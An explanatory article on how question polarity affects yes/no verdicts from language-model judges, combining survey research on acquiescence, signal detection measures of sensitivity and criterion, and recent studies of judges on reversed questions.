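# Question polarity and yes-leaning in the verdicts of language-model judges

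## Yes/no verdicts and what surveys found about agreement

A language-model judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a piece of text, most often another model's answer. Developers use judges when there is more text than people can read and no simple program can check it. The verdict is usually "correct" or "incorrect", and the judge usually gives it by answering a yes/no question. The question can have either polarity, meaning it can ask whether the answer has some property or the opposite one, such as being correct or being incorrect. The choice makes no logical difference, but whether it affects a judge's verdicts has to be tested. Survey researchers studied the same problem in people for decades before language models existed.

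Suppose a model has worked out 17 × 24 and got 418. The product is 408. To the question "Is this answer correct?" a good judge returns "no"; to "Does this answer contain an error?" it returns "yes". The words are opposite and the verdict is the same. If a researcher puts both questions to one judge, in separate conversations so that neither response can affect the other, the pair can come out in four ways:

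| "Is this answer correct?" | "Does this answer contain an error?" | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Consistent: the answer is correct |
| no | yes | Consistent: the answer is incorrect |
| yes | yes | Contradiction: the judge affirms both |
| no | no | Contradiction: the judge denies both |

For 418 the top row is consistent but wrong, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. The bottom two rows are mistakes whether or not the answer is right, so a researcher can count them without knowing the right answers. A contradiction alone doesn't prove a lean towards either word. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would produce all four pairs equally often, and half of its pairs would be contradictions. Many more yes/yes pairs than no/no pairs, or the reverse, would point to a lean. However, "correct" and "free of errors" mean the same thing only for short answers.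 A long solution can reach the right number through a faulty step, and then yes/yes is a defensible description of it.

Some researchers write both versions of the question. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies the gap between how well models produce facts and how well they verify them, includes prompts with two settings. The judge must respond "True" if the answer is correct in one setting, and if it is incorrect in the other. More commonly, projects write only the version that asks whether the answer is correct.

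### Where the verdicts go

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) identifies three main jobs for judges, which are assessing models, helping to improve them, and helping to build datasets. Benchmark grading is a familiar example. *MedBrowseComp* (2025), a benchmark of medical research tasks, gives its judge the reference answer and the model's answer and requires a "yes" or "no" in a field named "correct". The prompt tells the judge to choose "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity, an instruction that discourages leniency.

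Yes/no verdicts are less visible in filtering. In *DKL* (2026), a project on teaching new knowledge to instruction-tuned models, a Llama model rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10, but the researchers kept only the pairs that scored 10, which turned the rating into a yes or a no. The filter cut one dataset from 2,269 pairs to 1,554 and removed about 71% of the pairs that human readers had marked as ill-formed. The project then used a second Llama model to mark generated answers as 0 or 1.

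Some training methods use a judge's verdict as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a judge a student model's solution to a mathematics problem and asks, "Is the response correct? Answer Yes or No only." The reward comes from the judge's logits for the two words, the raw scores from which the judge computes the probability of each. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge scores a response on about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and the combined score is the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model against five different judges and found that its later performance varied substantially depending on the judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that a bias in the verdicts can grow as it passes into trained models and annotated data. Companies also use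 judges in running products to moderate content, decide whether a draft needs another round of revision and arbitrate between agents, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes.

Two yes/no questions would expose contradictions, but developers ask only one, mostly because it takes less computation and the result is easy to use. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the solution's score. This takes one word of output and still gives a graded score, so a system can rank two solutions that would both have passed. Yes/no verdicts are also easy to add up, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the share of responses judged "correct" as the common way to summarise an evaluation. A second question doubles the computation and leaves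 the developer with contradictory pairs to resolve. Questionnaire designers had much the same reasons for using such questions. In *Survey Research*, a review of the field, Krosnick (1999) attributes the popularity of yes/no and agree/disagree items to their being easy to write and administer.

A lean towards "yes" affects some of these uses more than others. If it raised the score of every solution to a problem by the same amount, the ranking would not change, and a system that only picks the top solution would be unaffected. A pass rate would be inflated, because every extra "yes" counts as a pass.

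### How an approving judge comes to look accurate

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this damage when wrong answers are rare. Two other rates show it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge calls correct, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect answers that it calls incorrect. Both rates depend on what the verdict means, whichever word the judge uses. If the question is "Does this answer contain an error?", a "no" about a correct answer counts towards the TPR.

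In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Measured against those labels, most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (TPR) but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (TNR). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, but also the lowest TPR, 83.8%.

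The table applies these proportions to 1,000 answers, 925 of them correct and 75 incorrect. The first judge approves everything, the second has rates close to the typical ones, and the last has Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR.

| Judge | Correct answers: approved / rejected | Incorrect answers: approved / rejected | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
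|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 925 / 0 | 75 / 0 | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Near-typical rates | 888 / 37 | 57 / 18 | 96% | 24% | 90.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates | 775 / 150 | 35 / 40 | 84% | 53% | 81.5% | 69% |

When judges are ranked by accuracy, the one that never reads the answers comes first and the one that catches most errors comes last. Balanced accuracy reverses the order. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges because neither of its two components depends on how many wrong answers the test set contains.

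Their argument rests on a short piece of algebra. Let x be the true share of correct answers from some model, and y the share that the judge calls correct. Then

y = TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x)

The left-hand product is the share of answers that are correct and approved by the judge, and the other is the share that are incorrect but still approved. The difference in y between two models equals their difference in x multiplied by (TPR + TNR − 1). For the near-typical judge that factor is 0.20, so a real gap of ten percentage points shrinks to two. For the judge that approves everything the factor is zero, and every model scores 100%.

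The same formula gives the error for a single model, and the direction of that error depends on the model's true accuracy. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates that of any model above it. For the near-typical judge in the table, the threshold is 95%, so it will overstate the accuracy of almost every model it grades.

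These rates don't show why a judge errs. A judge with a high TPR and a low TNR on "Is this answer correct?" may tend to say "yes" whatever the question, or it may judge answers too leniently. Telling these apart requires asking the reversed question as well.

### Acquiescence in people

Survey researchers call the habit of saying "yes" acquiescence. Krosnick defines it as the tendency to "endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". It differs from sycophancy, in which a model sides with a view that the user has expressed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a bare yes/no question expresses no such view. Acquiescence also differs from position bias, the tendency to favour whichever option comes first or last. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the model MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the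 two answers it was comparing were swapped.

There is extensive evidence that people acquiesce. If an experimenter asks no question and tells people to guess which response the experimenter has in mind, they guess "agree" much more often than "disagree". People who admit to guessing on true/false items choose "true" more often. People also do better on factual yes/no questions when the right answer is "yes", which is the same pattern as a judge whose TPR exceeds its TNR.

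Most of the evidence, though, comes from pairs of opposed statements, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". Responses to the two should have a correlation near −1. Across more than 40 studies the average was −0.22. Krosnick gives three further averages:

- In ten studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement and only 42% disagreed with its opposite.
- In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both.
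- In eight studies, the share of people agreeing with a statement was 14 points higher than the share choosing the same view when the question offered both sides.

From these he puts the average effect at about 10%. The figure is rough because only the top two comparisons measure the same thing. Everyone who agrees with a statement either rejects its opposite or agrees with that too, and everyone who rejects the opposite either agrees with the statement or rejects that too. Leaving aside people who give no opinion, the difference between these two groups is therefore the yes/yes share minus the no/no share. The top two comparisons estimate this difference from separate sets of studies, at 10 points (52 minus 42) and 12 points (22 minus 10). The 14 points measure how far the agree/disagree format moves people from what they choose when shown both sides. If acquiescence raised agreement equally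 for a statement and its reversal, that shift would be only half the 10- or 12-point difference, or five or six points. The studies covered different topics and people, so the mismatch refutes nothing, but "about 10%" is best read as an order of magnitude.

Why people acquiesce is less settled. Psychologists have mostly attributed it to personality, on the view that some people are simply agreeable. In support of this, a person's tendency to acquiesce correlates at about 0.75 with the same person's tendency a month later, though the correlation drops to about 0.35 after four years. But acquiescence on two sets of yes/no questions about different subjects, asked on the same occasion, correlates at only 0.16, so a general disposition explains little of it. Sociologists have suggested that people of lower status defer to what an interviewer of higher status seems to assert. Some studies found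 more acquiescence among lower-status respondents, and just as many did not. People may also agree partly because it is more polite than disagreeing.

Krosnick prefers to explain acquiescence by low effort, which he calls satisficing. People settle for a passable response instead of working out the best one. Faced with an assertion, most people start by looking for reasons to agree with it, and those who tire early stop before they reach the reasons against it. Others don't search at all and say "yes" because it seems polite. This account fits many separate findings. Acquiescence rises when questions are hard, when respondents are tired or have been encouraged to guess, and when interviews are by telephone rather than face to face. It is also more common among people with limited cognitive skills, and *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* cites a range of survey experiments in which the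 most educated respondents were the least susceptible. But the account also implies that people who care little about a topic, or have little confidence in their opinion on it, should make less effort and so acquiesce more, and they do not.

Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), consider the simpler possibility that people default to "yes" because it is the more frequent response in the language they hear. Language models are a convenient test of this idea because they learn from word frequencies and have no interviewer to please. However, the leanings of the 16 models they tested were too mixed to support it.

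The standard remedy does not depend on which explanation is right. Questionnaire designers write half the items so that agreement counts towards the trait, and half so that it counts against it. On a ten-item sociability scale, someone who agrees with everything scores ten if all the items point the same way, and five if half are reversed. The importance of this became clear in research on authoritarian personalities, where a group could look authoritarian just by agreeing readily if agreement always counted as authoritarian. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* recounts that Campbell and colleagues warned in 1960 that acquiescence was likely to undermine that research, because less educated people agreed more readily.

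Balancing keeps a habit of agreeing from being counted as sociability, but the resulting five out of ten still doesn't measure how sociable that person is. The cancellation also works only if acquiescence is equally strong on both kinds of item. And a reversed item often contains a "not", so a respondent who overlooks the word gives the same pair of responses as one who agrees with everything. Saris and Krosnick (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, examine an alternative that replaces the agree/disagree options with ones that describe what is being measured, for instance by asking how much someone enjoys socializing. For a judge, the equivalent would be "Is this answer correct or incorrect?" Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used a neutral question of this sort as the baseline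 for a study in which models, in English, leaned towards "no".

A reversed pair is in effect a balanced questionnaire with two items. Unlike in an opinion survey, the judge can answer the second question with no memory of the first, and many items have a known right answer.

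## Three reasons a judge may say "correct" too often

A yes-lean and leniency can both make a judge call too many answers correct. A yes-lean makes the judge favor the response "yes", while leniency makes it favor the verdict "correct", whichever word expresses it. Misread negation causes errors only on reversed questions, when the judge takes "Is this answer incorrect?" for "Is this answer correct?" If the answer is incorrect, the judge says "no" to both questions, and its "no" to the reversed question marks the answer correct. If the answer is correct, it says "yes" to both, and its "yes" to the reversed question marks the answer incorrect.

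### One example, three faults

Suppose a judge evaluates the answer on a random 60% of calls, with 80% accuracy, and automatically says "yes" on the other 40%. When asked "Is this answer correct?", it approves a correct answer on 48% of calls by evaluating it (0.6 × 0.8) and on another 40% automatically, so its TPR is 0.88. It can reject an incorrect answer only when it evaluates the answer, so its TNR is 0.48. When the question is "Does this answer contain an error?", the automatic "yes" means "incorrect", so the TPR falls to 0.48 and the TNR rises to 0.88.

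If the same judge instead returns the verdict "correct" on those 40% of calls, rather than the word "yes", the rates on "Is this answer correct?" are again 0.88 and 0.48. On the reversed question, this lenient judge says "no" on those calls without assessing the answer, so the rates stay the same.

A judge may instead only misread negation, judging every answer on its merits but overlooking the reversal in 20% of reversed questions. Its rates are both 0.80 on "Is this answer correct?". On "Is this answer incorrect?" both fall to 0.68, because it is right on 80% of the questions it reads properly and 20% of those it misreads (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

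No amount of data from "Is this answer correct?" can separate the yes-leaning judge from the lenient one, and much of the evidence on leniency comes from a single question. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper that is also called *Judging the Judges*, had models mark answers to trivia questions with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c, and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊. Both numbers follow from the two rates:

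P_c = TPR + TNR − 1

P₊ = (1 − TNR) / (1 − P_c)

In Thakur and colleagues' table, P₊ was above 0.5 for ten of the 11 judges, including GPT-4 at 0.69 and Llama-2 70B at 0.99. They call this a leniency bias. But a preference for the word "correct" would have produced the same estimates as a generous standard. In the example, the yes-leaning judge and the lenient judge both get a P_c of 0.36 and a P₊ of 0.81.

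Newer judges make far fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can still be one-sided. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the reference answers provided. The models averaged 96.5% accuracy. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are wrong approvals, fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models. The study did not include a reversed question, so these shifts could be in either the response or the verdict.

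Their measure also depends on the mix of answers. The judge with rates of 0.88 and 0.48 scores 81% on it if half the answers are correct, and 26% if 925 in 1,000 are. Judges that graded the same 600 answers can still be compared, but the percentages won't carry over to another test set. Some labels may also be wrong, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth where at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed. A mistake that nearly all the judges made would therefore count as a correct verdict.

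### Ability and lean as separate numbers

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives each judge one number for ability and another for lean. It treats the judge as placing each answer on a scale of apparent correctness and saying "correct" when the answer lands above a threshold. Correct answers land higher on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d') measures ability as the distance between the two groups' averages, in units of the groups' spread. The criterion (c) measures lean as the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

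If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, two formulas give the chance of the verdict "correct". *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses them for a memory test in which people say whether they have seen an item before. For a judge they become:

P("correct" | correct answer) = Φ(d'/2 − c)

P("correct" | incorrect answer) = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

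Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A negative c raises both probabilities, so the judge approves more answers of each kind. To get d' and c from data, let H be the TPR, let F be the share of incorrect answers that the judge approves (1 − TNR), and let z be the inverse of Φ. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

For rates of 0.88 and 0.48, H is 0.88 and F is 0.52. Their z values are 1.17 and 0.05, so d' is 1.12 and c is −0.61. The table shows the same calculation for each judge in the example.

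| Judge | Question | TPR | TNR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | either | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Yes-leaning | Is it correct? | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.12 | −0.61 |
| Yes-leaning | Does it contain an error? | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1.12 | +0.61 |
| Lenient | either | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.12 | −0.61 |
| Misreads negation | Is it correct? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Misreads negation | Is it incorrect? | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0 |

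Reversing the question flips the sign of c for the yes-leaning judge but doesn't change c for the lenient one. Misreading leaves c at zero and lowers d' only on the reversed question. A drop in d' doesn't prove misreading, though, since a judge may find the reversed question harder. The yes-leaning judge has the same d' on both questions, well below the 1.68 of a judge with no fault, because it ignores the evidence on 40% of calls. A judge that weighed every answer but had a lower threshold would still have a d' of 1.68.

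Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a clear case of misread negation in two base models (models not trained as assistants). The models had to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Without the "not", both models scored a d' of at least 4.38. With it, OLMo 2 fell to 0.80 and Apertus to −0.88, so Apertus rated false negated statements as truer than true ones. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the true negated statements from the false ones perfectly, so the models' responses failed to use information that was present internally. Both models also answered "False" almost every time, which shows that a judge can lean toward one answer and misread negation at once.

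After supervised fine-tuning, the two models scored 3.36 and 4.54 (the highest possible score) on the negated statements. Two of the other four base models had not made this mistake. This suggests that short, plain negations are a small problem for finished assistants, though the test put the "not" in the statement rather than in the question about it.

### The average and the difference of a reversed pair

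A researcher with both halves of a reversed pair can separate the two leans by finding the share of answers the judge calls correct under each question, then taking the average and difference of the two shares. For correct answers, the yes-leaning judge's shares are 0.88 and 0.48, so the average is 0.68 and the difference is 0.40. For incorrect answers, they are 0.52 and 0.12, so the average is 0.32 and the difference is again 0.40. This difference equals the share of calls on which the judge said "yes" by reflex.

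As in a balanced questionnaire, a yes-lean cancels in the average and adds up in the difference. Leniency pushes the verdict the same way both times, so it stays in the average and drops out of the difference. The average therefore estimates the judge's actual judgment, leniency included. Checking whether that judgment is too generous requires known right answers. The criterion c splits in the same way: for the yes-leaning judge, the average is 0 and half the difference is −0.61, and for the lenient judge these values are reversed.

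Misreading negation can look like a yes-lean. For the misreading judge, the difference is +0.12 on correct answers (0.80 minus 0.68) and −0.12 on incorrect ones (0.20 minus 0.32). These cancel if half the answers are correct. If 92.5% are correct, as in the feedback that Jain and colleagues studied, the overall difference is about +0.10 and the judge seems to lean towards "yes". Computing the difference separately for correct and incorrect answers distinguishes misreading from a real yes-lean, which gives a difference of the same sign in both groups.

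Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied this split to 16 models that had to decide when to act rather than grade answers. Each question described a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asked whether using the tool was a wise choice. Three reversed versions asked, for example, whether it was a mistake. A fixed rule scored how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3. A model's criterion was the score at which it became more likely than not to endorse using the tool, so a positive criterion means the model was reluctant to endorse it.

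On the "wise choice" question, GLM-4-32B and phi-4 both looked reluctant, with criteria of +2.56 and +1.45. With the reversed questions included, GLM-4-32B had an average criterion of −0.86 and a preference for the word "no" worth 3.42 points, so its apparent reluctance was a no-lean. Phi-4 had an average of +2.19 and a slight preference for "yes", so it was more reluctant than the single question had suggested. Three Qwen3.5 models resembled GLM-4-32B, and the other twelve models stayed reluctant after the correction. As a check, Dong and colleagues ran the split on a model that returns a probability instead of a word. The measured preference was −0.20 ± 0.24, which is compatible with zero.

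The same arithmetic changes the reading of Braun's study, which reports that models questioned in English lean towards "no" whatever "no" means. Braun asked five models 3,394 English questions in several wordings, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". Braun compared how often a model answered "no" under both wordings with how often it chose "void" (or its equivalent) when a neutral question offered both options. But "no" means "void" only in the "agree" wording, and means "valid" in the "disagree" wording.

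Comparing the two wordings directly avoids this. A consistent model says "yes" to "Do you agree?" as often as it says "no" to "Do you disagree?". Llama-3.3-70B said "yes" to the first 1,289 times and "no" to the second 269 times, a difference of 30 percentage points toward "yes". The difference was between 20 and 28 points for three other models and −2 for GPT-4o. Misreading "disagree" as "agree" could account for two of the four large differences, but not for those of Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-24B. Misreading alone would have put Llama-3.3-70B's count of "no" between 1,289 (if it misread none of the questions) and 2,105 (if it misread all of them), but the count was 269.

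Averaged over the two wordings, all five models chose the "valid" side less often than under the neutral question. GPT-4o chose it 43% of the time, compared with 63% under the neutral question. Part of the drop may come from the neutral question, which always listed the "valid" side first. The counts are therefore consistent with stricter verdicts in all five models, plus a yes-lean in at least two.

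The lean can go either way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It scores each model by the lower of two accuracies, one for items where "yes" is right and one for items where "no" is right, so a model that always gives the same word scores zero. Applied to both questions of the example, this rule gives the yes-leaning judge 0.48 and the lenient judge 0.68. It penalises a yes-lean but not leniency, because the lenient judge does equally well on both groups of items. A lean towards a word can also have more than one source. As *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* points out, a single "yes" combines the word itself, its place among the printed options and the act of endorsing.

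### Contradictions without a lean

The inconsistency rate, the share of reversed pairs on which a judge contradicts itself, is a poor measure of a lean. If half the answers are correct and a judge's mistakes on the two questions are independent, even the judge with no fault contradicts itself on 32% of pairs. It is right 80% of the time on each question, so it gets exactly one of the two right with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2.

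| Judge | yes/yes | no/no | Inconsistency rate | yes/yes minus no/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 16% | 16% | 32% | 0 |
| Lenient | 18% | 18% | 36% | 0 |
| Misreads negation | 20% | 20% | 39% | 0 |
| Yes-leaning | 46% | 6% | 52% | 40 points |

The yes-lean shows up in the last column but mostly not in the inconsistency rate. The rate also depends on whether a judge makes the same mistakes under both questions. If the judge with no fault did, it would never contradict itself.

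Judges' verdicts can change even when the polarity stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges choose the better of two responses under two prompts that differed only in style, with 20 trials for each of ten questions. The response that won most trials changed in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. The sample is small, but a researcher who finds 25% contradictions between two polarities should first check how many would occur with any rewording.

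### Where a lean shows most

A judge can lean toward "yes" by reflex or because its threshold has moved. The judge in the example leans by reflex, saying "yes" to 40% of all answers regardless of what they say, including absurd ones. A moved threshold changes the verdict only on answers between the old threshold and the new one, where the judge was nearly indifferent.

Suppose a lean adds one unit to the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no"). A 50% probability of "yes" then rises to 73%, but 99% rises only to 99.6%, and 1% only to 2.7%. The lean would look large on a test set of borderline answers and hardly show on a set of easy ones, so two studies of the same judge can report very different leans and both be right.

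Some evidence favours the threshold account. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them in advance what share were AI-written. In the base models, raising that share shifted the log-odds by nearly the same amount for every text. In the post-trained models, the shift varied widely between texts, so a single shift in the threshold describes them less well. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, all 60 judge designs gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers, so the large differences in leniency came from the other 171.

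Reflexive approval also occurs, at least in older models. When Thakur and colleagues submitted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to every trivia question, some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, marked many of these answers as correct. The researchers suspect that the judge graded one of the reference answers by mistake. Obviously wrong answers are an easy way to distinguish reflexive approval from a moved threshold, because a judge with a moved threshold will still reject them.

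### What the method assumes

Splitting a pair into average and difference makes sense only if the two questions are true opposites. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes the general point that when two wordings can legitimately mean different things, different responses are not evidence of failure. For example, if one solution in ten reaches the right result through a faulty step, even a flawless judge will show a difference of ten points. Some wordings have no clear opposite. Braun notes that "yes" to "Don't you agree?" may express agreement or disagreement.

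The method also assumes that wording changes c but not d'. Laubrock tested something close to this with the authorship question. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changed c by 1.19 on average and d' by 0.14. Swapping the order of the two options changed c by 0.78 and d' by 0.16. The changes in d' had no consistent direction, but in the test of the stated share they were statistically reliable in 28 of 72 comparisons. The assumption is therefore approximately true, and a small lean could be hard to tell from noise in d'.

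Neither manipulation reversed the question. Dong and colleagues came closer to doing so. When they reworded their question five ways without changing its polarity, the models' ranking by sensitivity stayed nearly the same, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.94. The reversed versions gave noisier results, and for two of the 16 models none of them gave a usable estimate of the criterion. Dong and colleagues also trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activity had been shifted towards "yes". This moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, so the two can be separated inside a model, even if rewording the question won't always separate them cleanly.

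Sampling temperature controls how random a model's output is. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, expected it to move only the criterion in three small models that answered factual questions, but found that it also moved sensitivity. Results for the two polarities are therefore not comparable if they were tested at different temperatures.

Cacioli also found that the evidence for right answers and the evidence for wrong answers had different spreads, although the formulas for d' and c require equal ones. At a temperature of 1, the estimated ratio of the two spreads was about 0.6 for the two instruction-tuned models. With a ratio of 0.6, moving a judge's threshold enough to raise its TNR from 0.48 to 0.88 would also raise its d' from 1.12 to 1.61, with no change in ability. This matters for reversed pairs because a yes-lean moves the threshold by about that much between the two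 questions. Laubrock avoids the problem by computing sensitivity from the model's probabilities for the two responses, which rank the items without using a threshold.

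## What judges do when the question is reversed

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of reversed questions on judges in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. They gave 14 models about 3,300 reversed pairs each, and every model contradicted itself on some of them. Average inconsistency ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. When the models contradicted themselves, Llama models more often said "yes" to both questions, and OpenAI's models more often said "no" to both. Other studies also find that models contradict themselves, but they complicate this pattern of "yes" and "no" answers.

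### Fourteen judges on four tasks

The pairs came from four existing datasets. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to break its safety rules, and the judge decides whether it worked.

| Task | Items | Question | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 answers | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? |
| Jailbreak detection | 300 responses | Did the response provide concrete guidance towards the prohibited goal? | Did the response avoid such guidance? |
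| Toxicity | 1,000 texts | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? |
| Grammar | 1,000 sentences | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? |

Each judge wrote a one-sentence rationale and then "Yes" or "No", at a sampling temperature of zero where the model allowed it. Hwang and colleagues computed the inconsistency rate, an acquiescence score, and task-induced bias. The acquiescence score is the share of "yes" answers across both questions minus 50%. A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so it scores zero regardless of the items. The score also equals half the gap between the rates of yes/yes and no/no pairs, so a judge with 7% yes/yes pairs and 2% no/no pairs scores +2.5 points. Task-induced bias is how much more often judges say "yes" on one task than they do overall.

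A positive score means a real surplus of "yes", because the formula in the appendix subtracts one half. The main text describes the scores as mean-centred, which could mean that the average of the 14 judges was subtracted instead. That would remove any lean that all of them shared. But the published scores fit the formula, since they add up to −18.7, and scores centred on their own mean would add up to zero.

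The last two columns of the table are approximate values calculated from the published rates. They weight each task by its number of items, as the acquiescence score does, while the average inconsistency weights the four tasks equally.

| Judge | Average inconsistency | Acquiescence score (points) | yes/yes pairs | no/no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 | 32% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +2.2 | 12% | 8% |
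| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0% | +1.2 | 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.7% | +0.2 | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 | 11% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.7% | −2.9 | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −3.5 | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.2% | +1.3 | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 | 5% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 7.6% | −0.9 | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 | 3% | 4% |
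| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 | 1% | 4% |

The stronger judges have small scores because they contradict themselves on few items. About four in five of these contradictions are no/no for GPT-5 and yes/yes for Llama 3.3 70B. With this many pairs, chance would typically move either score by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, so the leans are real on these items, even though they decide few verdicts. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the rates may not hold for today's strongest models.

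Qwen 2.5 3B is the extreme case. It answered "no" to both questions on nearly half of all items, and Hwang and colleagues, who read a sample of its output, describe it as defaulting to "no".

A judge can score near zero and still answer inconsistently. Llama 3.2 1B scores +0.2, yet it gave the same word in answer to both questions on 92% of the grammar items, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Either the model strongly favoured one word on this task and the other word elsewhere, or it did not distinguish "correct" from "incorrect". The published figures are not enough to tell which.

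Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items and on no more than 18% of the items in any other task. A lean towards "no" can't fully explain this. If all the toxicity contradictions had been no/no, the model's score would have been −6.8 or lower, but it was −3.5, so some must have been yes/yes. Reading "non-toxic" as "toxic" would produce both kinds of contradiction, since half of the texts were toxic.

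Some contradictions would have occurred without any reversal. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with 5.7% for the reversed pairs. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause, but a general sensitivity to wording could be, because they didn't test rewordings that kept the same polarity. Such rewordings can matter as much as a reversal. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, replaced "Is this statement correct?" with "Is this speaker correct?" and found that performance changed by about 9% on average. GPT-4o-mini became too agreeable, and Llama-8B-Instruct too critical.

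The jailbreak questions are also a problem because "provide guidance" and "avoid guidance" are not exact opposites. A response can be too vague to count as concrete guidance and still not avoid the subject. In one published example, a response about stealing from a charity suggested setting up a fake one. GPT-5 said "no" when asked whether the response provided guidance, because the suggestion was vague, and "no" when asked whether it avoided guidance, because a fake charity is a specific tactic. Hwang and colleagues fairly describe this as flawed reasoning that justifies an inconsistent verdict, but the item is also borderline, so a slight lean is enough to change the verdict. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.7% of the jailbreak items and 2.1% of the toxicity items.

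After adjusting for each judge's overall score, Hwang and colleagues found that judges leaned towards "yes" on grammar and toxicity and towards "no" on jailbreaks and truthfulness. Even a careful judge will give a surplus of "no" answers on jailbreaks if many responses neither give concrete guidance nor quite avoid giving it.

### The lean to "no" in Braun's study

Braun reported the lean to "no" in English after testing five models on nine tasks with legal texts. In the seven English tasks, the models had to judge, for instance, whether a clause caps liability or whether a sentence defines a term. In the other two, one German and one Polish, they had to judge whether a clause in a consumer contract is unlawful or unfair. Braun put each question in five wordings: the neutral, "agree" and "disagree" ones discussed earlier, a plain yes/no question, and "Don't you agree that ...?" The models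 had to respond with a single word and no reasoning.

In English, the models answered "no" under every yes/no wording more often than they chose the second option under the neutral one, except for Llama-3.3-70B on the "disagree" question. This finding depends on the neutral question as a baseline, and the answers to that question were themselves skewed. About half of the English items had the property in question, but the models chose the option that named it, which always came first, for between 52% and 88% of all the items. Mistral-24B chose "Cap" over "Uncapped" for all 1,246 liability clauses, though half had no cap. Compared with a baseline like that, more accurate answers will look like a lean to "no". For four of the five models, the share of "yes" answers to "Do you agree?" was closer to the true share of items with the property than the neutral result was.

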